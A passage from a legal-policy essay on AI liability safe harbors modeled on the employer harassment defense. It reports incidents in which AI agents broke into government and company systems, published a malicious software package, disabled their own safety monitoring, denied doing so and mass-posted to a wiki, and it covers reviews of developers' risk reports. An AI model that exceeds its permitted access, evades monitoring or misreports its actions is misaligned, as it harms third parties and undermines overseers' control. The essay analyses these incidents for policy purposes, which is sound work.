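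In the invented example of the $100 million product, real care still left $2 million of expected harm. Dropping the requirement that the victim acted unreasonably would shift that loss from the developer to the victims. It would also abandon the harassment defense's stated rule, which courts have often not followed, that a blameless victim can recover even from a careful employer.

Heise and Sherwyn's proposal to drop the half of the harassment defense that concerns the victim's conduct makes more sense in a workplace, where correction helps the victim if she still works there. Correcting an AI system usually protects people it might harm later, but does nothing for someone who has already lost a job or private data.

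A legislature could also shift the burden of speaking up to the firm, requiring it to look for victims and tell them about the harm when they cannot protect themselves until they know. For example, a hospital that learns of a break-in can change its passwords, which is the kind of action to limit harm that the Court had in mind.

### Deployers and developers

A deployer that uses AI on its own staff or customers is in roughly the same position as an employer. It knows who is affected, can give them someone to complain to, and can switch the system off. Complaints from several people about the same fault will reach the same office.

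The developer of the underlying model is often far from the harm. Ayres and Balkin describe a chain in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, and they would make each company's duty depend on its role. The developer may learn of an injury months later or never. But it is usually the only one that can retrain the model, and it can see patterns across thousands of customers that no single customer could. If a diagnostic system misreads children's scans, the hospital can notice the errors but needs the developer, which may not know about them, to repair the system. Reasonable care by both should include a working channel between them, which the harassment defense does not address.

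| Element of the defense | Employer, for a supervisor | Deployer, for AI used on its staff or customers | Developer, for a model that harms a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Yes | Unsettled, likelier if courts treat AI as an employee | Mostly negligence, possibly products liability |
| No defense after an official act | Dismissal, demotion | Rejected applicant, refused loan | Seldom relevant |
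| Prevention | Policy and training | Choosing and testing the system, human review | Testing, safeguards, secure test environments |
| Prompt correction | Investigate and discipline | Restrict the system or switch it off | Retrain or patch, warn deployers and victims |
| Victim could have complained | Usually | Often | Seldom |

The distinction between the last two columns changes when a developer runs its own model. In both 2026 events below, the developer controlled the model when it did the damage, as a deployer would, but the victims were strangers.

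### The Medicare breach: was the correction prompt?

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government website, then broke into another, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed a government address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message the next afternoon. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data.

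Australian law would govern any claim, but the case is a good test of what "prompt correction" means. In OpenAI's favor, it found the breach without any complaint, by reviewing billions of its own training and test runs. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI also blocked live internet access in the research environments and increased its monitoring. It delayed telling the government to establish the facts, much as an employer might wait to finish an investigation. The government was also slow, taking nine days after the email to inform the prime minister's office.

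The case against OpenAI is that it fixed the problem only on its own side. Its agent had found a hole in a government server, and only the government could close it. OpenAI first reported the hole 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team recorded the incident. A firm reporting its own violation to the EPA would have had 21 days. Before OpenAI reported the hole, someone with worse intentions could have used it.

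In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and accepted that it should have responded better. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) quotes the company conceding that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information.

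The outcome would depend on how a statute defined correction. OpenAI would have a good argument if correction meant investigating and fixing its own system, which is roughly what courts have required of employers. It would probably lose if correction required prompt notice to the victim. Notice matters more than the fix to a victim who has no other way to learn of the harm.

### Anthropic's security tests: was the prevention reasonable?

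To test whether a new model can hack, developers give it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when several of these exercises, in an environment run by the outside testing firm Irregular, mistakenly had live internet access. The instructions told the models they had none.

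Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

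Anthropic could argue that it had taken reasonable care, since testing a model's dangerous abilities before release is itself a precaution. It had hired specialists, and the test design called for a sealed environment. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began reviewing its records within two days. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day and notified the testing firm and the affected organizations four days later.

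The affected companies could answer with the Learned Hand formula. A model told to hack, running without the safeguards of the released versions, has a real chance of doing damage if it gets out, and checking whether the test machine can reach the internet takes little effort. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defense and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the data. Anthropic had already reported milder recklessness in earlier models, and a victim's lawyer would compare those reports to the two complaints Wal-Mart had received before Hunt's.

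Courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen, so it may not help Anthropic to argue that nobody would have predicted a model mistaking a real company for a fictional one. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts a 1949 case in which a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat caught fire and set off an explosion. The company was liable because a gasoline explosion was foreseeable, even if the rat's role in it was not. Likewise, a hacking test reaching real computers is the kind of accident that sealing the environment was supposed to prevent.

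On these facts the companies have the better argument about prevention, mainly because the missing check would have been so easy to do. A court that examined Anthropic as lightly as the Seventh Circuit examined Wal-Mart might still find for Anthropic, since it had procedures and expert help and responded quickly.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values and judgment. In September, after the replays, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also arranged an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. This candor is good evidence of correction, but it also gives victims evidence that prevention was inadequate. A safe harbor that required both prevention and correction would therefore both reward and penalize an honest investigation.

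### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

Harassment is common enough for employers to learn from past cases. The same is true of many AI harms, such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy or a screening system marking down older applicants. A firm can count the errors, change the system and count again. Correcting these harms quickly matters a great deal because the next case will come soon.

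A catastrophe may have no earlier case to learn from, and correction comes after the loss. The defense then rests almost entirely on prevention, the part that courts have examined least closely in harassment cases. Testing helps less than one might hope when failures are rare. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who had read a random tenth of them would have had only about an even chance of seeing one:

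1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

A clean record does not settle the question either. By a standard rule of thumb, a firm that sees no failures in *n* independent runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 141,006 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as one in 47,000. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss could be up to $21,000 a run, so a jury could not tell from the record whether skipping a $5,000 precaution was negligent.

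A record of smaller failures of the same kind is the best substitute for a record of earlier catastrophes. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents. If one of its models later did serious damage by breaking into someone else's system, a court could ask what the company had changed after those incidents, just as the judges in *Hunt* could have asked what Wal-Mart learned from Toyanna Campbell's complaints.

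## Could a court tell real AI safety work from paperwork?

A court could tell real safety work from paperwork for some kinds of work. An expert can rerun tests of whether a model's safeguards block dangerous requests, and logs can show whether a developer kept a specific promise. It is much harder to judge whether a model will act against its developer's wishes, because researchers have no settled way to measure that. In 2026, expert reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but they found that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish this.

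### What a judge would see

Suppose a model built by one of the largest developers does serious damage, and the developer claims the protection of a reasonable-care safe harbor. It could bring these records to court:

| Record | Contents | Who has to produce it | How a court could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk | The largest developers, under California law | Compare its promises with logs and release dates |
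| Model report | Test results and known risks of one model, usually published at release | Frontier developers, under California law | Rerun the tests |
| Risk report | The developer's argument that the risk from its models is acceptable | Nobody has to publish one, but the largest developers must send California officials summaries of the risks from internal use | Give outside reviewers the underlying data |
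| Outside evaluation | Tests or reviews by an organization such as METR | Nobody in California, though the largest developers must state how far outsiders were involved | Ask what access the evaluators had and who could edit their text |
| Incident disclosure | What went wrong and what the developer changed | Frontier developers, to California officials, for the most serious incidents | Search the logs for incidents that nobody reported |

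The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full versions for five years, so a court could later obtain them.

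New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027, including a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for a framework, model reports, incident reports and, in most cases, outside evaluators.

Of these documents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest to a legal argument. It breaks the company's case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) into smaller claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. The report also lists limitations and includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

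Attaching legal penalties to a document can make it weaker. Anthropic has a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the compliance framework is the weaker of the two and does not bind the company's internal use of its models at all. Calvin also objected that the latest version of the voluntary policy had dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A fast-changing field does need some flexibility, but a court that held Anthropic only to the compliance framework would be applying the easier test.

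### Do the documents match what developers do?

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026. In the February report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

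In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

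This was a fairly light review, based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or blacked out parts of it, but did neither.

The October finding matters for a safe harbor because a developer with limited models can reach the right conclusion without taking much care. If a judge asked only whether the risk assessment was correct, the developer would get credit for something its safety work did not achieve. The correct assessment would also be a poor guide to the safety of the developer's next model, which may be able to do more damage.

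In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Under a safe harbor that required a developer to follow its own framework, a dispute like this could decide the case, because crossing a threshold triggers the extra precautions.

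A judge would have trouble settling that dispute from public documents. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to conclude from it as a whole.

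Documents can also be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had to make its past risk rating worse. A court that decided a case during those eleven months would have had only the more favorable rating.

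OpenAI's monitoring failed in a different way. In October 2026 the company disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehavior. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

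A developer could therefore truthfully say its policy is to monitor its agents even while some of them ran unmonitored. Under a rule like Utah's, which requires a firm to be following its whole policy at the time of the violation, the developer could lose the defense because of such a lapse. OpenAI's disclosure helps show that it corrected the problem, since outsiders were unlikely to discover it themselves.

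OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident. Researchers found that its agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CTech quotes OpenAI as saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

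California's reporting duty probably would not have covered the wiki posts. It mostly covers incidents involving death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. So a developer could comply with the law and still leave a court with an incomplete record of warnings.

Most of the problems described here involve Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because those companies published them or let outsiders look. A developer that let in no outside reviewers would have fewer known faults, so a court that compared developers by counting known faults would penalize the more open ones.

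### Scoring companies against their promises

Several studies grade many companies at once. One of them, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on eight promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

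The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, regularly publishes an AI Safety Index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition, according to Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). Anthropic ranked first, but the index found that the industry as a whole fell short on existential threats, as Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

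These scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company that secures its model weights well could score zero if it publishes nothing about it, while one with mediocre security could do well by writing about it at length. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what companies do in practice. They are better evidence of a broken or withdrawn promise, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. That could matter in court if a developer dropped a precaution shortly before the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

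### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 has required documents about AI hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) puts the penalty at $500 for a first violation and more for later ones.

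The main figure in the audit is an impact ratio for each race and sex:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most often selected group

If a tool advances 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue.

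*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) criticizes the city's rules for leaving so much to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The paper uses the law to illustrate problems that would arise in AI audits generally.

Few employers published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

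The low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or is ignoring the law.

City officials did little better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to a compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits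 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little proactive enforcement and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

Local Law 144 requires audits but, unlike a safe harbor, gives employers no protection for publishing them, and a published audit may provide evidence to someone who wants to sue. If an audit earned protection from lawsuits, many more employers would publish one, just as nearly all large employers adopted harassment policies. The missing documents are therefore a poor guide to how a safe harbor would work. The enforcement record is more worrying, because officials missed possible violations of simple requirements, and a developer's risk report is far harder to check than a hiring audit.

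### What counts as reasonable care now

Published standards for managing AI risk include NIST's framework and the international standard ISO 42001. They are voluntary, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that a jury may consider them when deciding what was reasonable. Following them would not guarantee a finding of reasonable care, because a court can find common practice itself careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat owner was held liable despite following ordinary practice.

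These standards mostly describe a process for identifying, measuring and managing risks. They don't specify which tests a frontier model must pass or what failure rate is acceptable. Two developers could both follow NIST's framework and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk about auditing AI companies for the risk of losing control of AI. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards worth auditing against.

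Standards for preventing misuse are further along. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. Two held, while the other two failed for less than $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use, so a developer without them could hardly argue that they were impossible. But like any standard based on current practice, it could be too low.

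Tests also become outdated. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do without writing harder tasks. By August, Anthropic's best tests of automated research had also reached their ceiling, and the company had changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A statute that named any of these tests in January would have been partly obsolete by the summer.

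The Learned Hand formula explains why the required care can rise while the precaution and its cost stay the same. Suppose it costs $5,000 to check that a testing environment has no internet connection, and a model that escaped could do $10 million of damage. These are invented numbers:

- Weaker model: a 1 in 100,000 chance of damage × $10 million = $100, so skipping the check is reasonable.
- Stronger model a year later: a 1 in 1,000 chance × $10 million = $10,000, so skipping it is negligent.

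Anthropic's testing failures in 2026 fit this pattern. Reviewing a sample of transcripts after a test may have been enough when a model that got online could do little there, but it was a poor safeguard for models that could break into a company's database.

By the time of a trial, the missing precaution may be routine, and a court will be tempted to blame the developer for not having taken it. Standards that carry a date could protect developers from such hindsight, but only if someone updates them quickly. Ohio gives firms a year to adjust to a revised cybersecurity framework, but Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" in about half that time.

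### Reasons to expect better than in harassment law

The main reason for optimism is that courts could have better evidence. The replays of Anthropic's break-ins showed that an expert can repeat a test on an AI model if the developer kept that version and the safeguards around it. OpenAI has rerun a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards, to see whether the safeguards worked. A court could order a similar replay to check whether a developer's claimed fix works.

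Logs let investigators go back and find what they missed. When Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests, its first search missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found them while gathering records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and the batch contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic still had the transcripts to search, whereas an employer that fails to interview a witness may never get another chance.

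That case also shows that outside reviewers can improve a company's own search before they have read anything. Reviewers' access to AI companies has been growing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part during those months, covering the risks from agents they use internally. In October, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, without a veto over what they publish on risk. Few employers would let outsiders examine and write about their harassment complaints on such terms.

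Outside evaluations vary widely, so a judge would have to look at the terms of each one. For a September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could edit the text, though METR approved the final version. The assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research, so a developer that presented it in court as proof of general safety would be overstating what METR had done.

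### Reasons to expect worse

Very few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for developers or depend on developers for access. A judge can tell whether a harassment complaint went unanswered for a month, but may have no idea which omission in a risk report matters. Courts could therefore defer more to these reports than they did to employers' harassment policies.

Nuclear power had decades of standards and professional inspectors, yet formal compliance could still hide danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's system of nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while serious problems persisted.

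Secrecy is less of an obstacle in court than for the public, because a judge can order a developer to hand over trade secrets under seal. But if developers could earn immunity by publishing documents, a case could end before the injured person sees any internal records. Many other cases would settle, as *Garcia* did, and the records would probably stay private.

AI can also write the paperwork. In the invented example of the $100 million product, the paper program cost $0.5 million. If AI cut that to $50,000, paperwork would become the cheaper choice once courts accepted it more than 55% of the time instead of 60%, so the lower cost makes little difference by itself. The greater danger is that AI could produce detailed test plans, meeting notes and incident reviews that used to be hard to write without doing the work. Courts might then accept paperwork more often.

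AI also makes real checking easier. After the break-ins, Anthropic's model reviewed more transcripts than any human team could have read. An injured person's expert could search a developer's logs in the same way. Such searches would favor careful developers if courts insisted on seeing logs and test results, which are harder to fake than a written account, particularly when an outsider holds a copy.

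Even a judge who wants to look closely faces a problem, because AI safety has few settled methods and expert testimony in federal court has to rest on reliable ones. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it. An expert who estimates the chance that a model is secretly misaligned may fail on all three.

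If the judge excluded both sides' experts, the result could depend on which side has the burden of proof. With the same documents, the developer would probably lose under an affirmative defense and win under a presumption of reasonable care.

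## What design would make paperwork insufficient?

Paperwork is insufficient when a firm that relies on it expects to get caught, or still has to pay for much of the harm after it qualifies for protection. Several rules would make one of these conditions more likely, but each has drawbacks. Legislators also have to decide who sets the standard of care. The fullest proposal would have government-licensed private bodies set it. California and Connecticut enacted weaker versions of that proposal in 2026.

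### How much protection the firm gets

Once a firm has qualified for immunity, it saves nothing in liability by making its product safer. One remedy is to reduce the damages instead of eliminating them. In the invented example of the $100 million product, suppose a firm that proves reasonable care pays half the damages. Courts still accept real care 95% of the time and the paper program with probability *a*. Adding the cost of precautions to the firm's share of the expected harm gives, in millions of dollars:

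Real care: 4 + 2 × (1 − 0.95 ÷ 2) = 5.05

Paper program: 0.5 + 9 × (1 − *a* ÷ 2)

If the safe harbor halves liability instead of eliminating it, paperwork is cheaper than real precautions only if courts accept it about 99% of the time, compared with 60% under full protection. The firm still pays for half the harm it causes, so it gains by preventing harm.

Halving the damages may be too small a reward to attract anyone. A careful firm should defeat a negligence claim anyway, so the discount is worth little to it. The discount is worth nothing to a firm that the reduced judgment would still bankrupt.

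A rebuttable presumption lets the victim answer the firm's evidence, and its effect depends on how much she has to prove. The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license private bodies to verify AI systems. A verified firm would be presumed not liable unless the victim proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that it did one of the things listed in the bill, such as misleading its verifier, and that this caused her injury. Clear and convincing evidence is a standard well above the usual "more likely than not". Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so the presumption comes close to immunity.

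Putting the burden of proof on the firm helps a victim who cannot see what happened inside it. Missing records then count against the firm, whereas they would help it if she had to prove carelessness. Careful small firms with poor records would sometimes lose as a result.

Placing the burden of proof on developers and deployers improves care only if courts insist on records that are hard to create without doing the work they describe. Employers bear the same burden in harassment cases and often meet it with a policy and a quick investigation.

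### What the firm has to show

A safe harbor could require results instead of procedures. The Ohio bill would require a verifier to set a measurable outcome, a baseline and a target for each risk it covers, and to keep checking that verified systems meet the target. For a companion chatbot, the outcome might be the share of simulated users in crisis whom it directs to help. If the target is 98% and the victim's expert reruns the test and gets 80%, a good safety manual would do little to help the firm.

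Such tests are expensive to build, and the firm has to repeat them after every significant update. The verifier has to keep its test cases secret and change them, or developers will train their systems to pass. Very rare disasters leave no results to measure, so a court would still have to judge the precautions themselves.

Protection could also end when a firm leaves a known problem uncorrected. In *Hunt*, that rule would have made the two earlier complaints the main issue in the case. Under the Ohio bill's version of the rule, the victim could overcome the presumption by showing that the firm hid a newly identified risk from its verifier, or ignored a correction the verifier ordered, and that this caused her injury.

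Firms may prefer not to know about faults, because an engineer who writes down a suspected fault creates evidence, and a lawyer may advise against it. A duty to monitor reduces this temptation, because a firm that fails to look also loses its protection. Large developers will always have a long list of known flaws, many of them trivial, so a workable rule would set the deadline by seriousness, perhaps days for a fault that has injured someone and months for one that produces harmless mistakes.

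Credit for early reporting is meant to reveal harms that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose a developer discovers that its AI agent has caused a $10 million loss, and the victims have a one in ten chance of tracing it to the developer. Staying silent costs the developer $1 million on average, so reporting saves it money only if the law cuts its liability by more than 90%. Federal sentencing guidelines give about that discount to a company that reports its own crime, but in a private lawsuit a cut that large would leave the victims with less than a tenth of their loss.

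A legislature could instead raise the cost of concealing harm. If concealed harm carried triple damages, silence would cost $3 million, and a discount of just over 70% would be enough to make disclosure cheaper. Regulators can also be lenient without reducing victims' compensation, as the EPA is with firms that report themselves and as the White House has asked agencies to be over AI incidents. That leniency matters only to firms that expect a regulator to act.

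### When protection should end

A ceiling would end protection once losses passed a set amount, because victims with large losses are hurt most if a court wrongly finds that the firm took reasonable care. Illinois's SB 3444 would do the reverse and protect developers only from liability for the largest harms.

Developers would lose the protection they probably want most, and might stay out of a voluntary scheme. A ceiling also creates a cliff. If it were set at $500 million, a firm could owe nothing for a $499 million loss but the full amount of a $501 million loss, so both sides would fight over the size of the loss. A legislature could remove the cliff by charging the firm only for the loss above the ceiling, but then the victims of a disaster would bear the first $500 million.

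Standards also need an end date, since some of the hardest tests of AI models became too easy within months in 2026. If a standard expires unless someone renews it, the firms that benefit from it have a reason to get it updated. The original version of California's SB 813 gave private certifiers three-year terms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Ohio bill would require the attorney general to revoke the license of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. It would also let verifiers change their requirements as soon as they gave notice, and the attorney general would have six months to object.

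Renewal can become a formality, especially if the agency in charge has few experts. A slow agency could also let a good standard lapse and leave careful firms unprotected. A short grace period would help, but three years already looks too long for tests of the most advanced models.

### Dean Ball's plan

Somebody has to write these standards and keep them current. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers the most detailed plan. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom and two other policy organizations. Under the plan, a government commission would license private bodies that had technical expertise and were independent of the AI industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, and a developer could choose a body, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit.

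In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort over harm users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. The private body could withdraw a developer's certification. The commission would periodically review each body and could revoke the license of one that ignored violations.

The safe harbor would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so it would exclude OpenAI's Medicare breach and Anthropic's security tests. Ball writes that few would dispute that OpenAI should face liability if one of its models escaped a test and defrauded people online. The safe harbor would also exclude claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

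Ball argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it when a criminal uses its electricity. Because people use intelligence in everything they do, Ball thinks almost any misuse would count as foreseeable to a company that sells intelligence. He also worries that juries without expertise would set the first standards, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

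The comparison with a telephone company is weaker than it looks because a telephone company cannot recognize a fraudulent call without listening to its customers, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse to write malicious code and measure how often it refuses. Negligence law would make the developer pay only for misuse that reasonable precautions would have prevented. A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, raised a related objection to an earlier essay, arguing that when a careless developer injures a stranger, one of them has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it more easily.

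Ball accepts that weaker versions could work. One would limit protection to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, firms would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. He notes that someone neutral would have to estimate the damage, because the plan is meant to avoid the litigation that normally produces such estimates. Another version would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption covering all tort claims, but Ball expects some firms would then decline to take part.

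A presumption of reasonable care is probably a better design than a full safe harbor, if the victim can rebut it with ordinary evidence of carelessness. A certificate would then be hard to overcome if it came from a strict body, but not if it came from a lax one. Under a full safe harbor, a court would never examine a certified developer's ordinary carelessness.

### SB 813 and the bills that followed

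California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began close to Ball's plan and ended much weaker. The March 2025 version made certification a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, and protected deployers as well as developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee thought the bill would encourage a "check-the-box" approach and give deployers a reason not to look for dangers.

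That April the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that only developers could use and that contrary evidence could rebut. Later amendments removed the presumption too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

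The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A state agency has until 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would assess AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

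Most courts would have admitted such an audit as evidence anyway. Even so, BSA's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warns that the provision may push companies to get audits defensively. BSA also objects that the law sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't make clear who decides which standards count. Defensive audits are a benefit to anyone who wants more outside checking. The larger risk is that judges will treat an audit by a state-designated body as nearly conclusive, despite the statute.

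Other legislatures took up the idea in 2026:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Role of the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed, starts January 2027 | Voluntary; relevant evidence in court |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, pilot starts October 2027 | Voluntary; supporting evidence in court |
| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Enacted | None yet; a state commission studies the idea |
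| Ohio HB 628 | In a House committee when last reported, in August | Voluntary; presumption against liability |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Compulsory yearly audit for the largest developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Compulsory audits for large developers |

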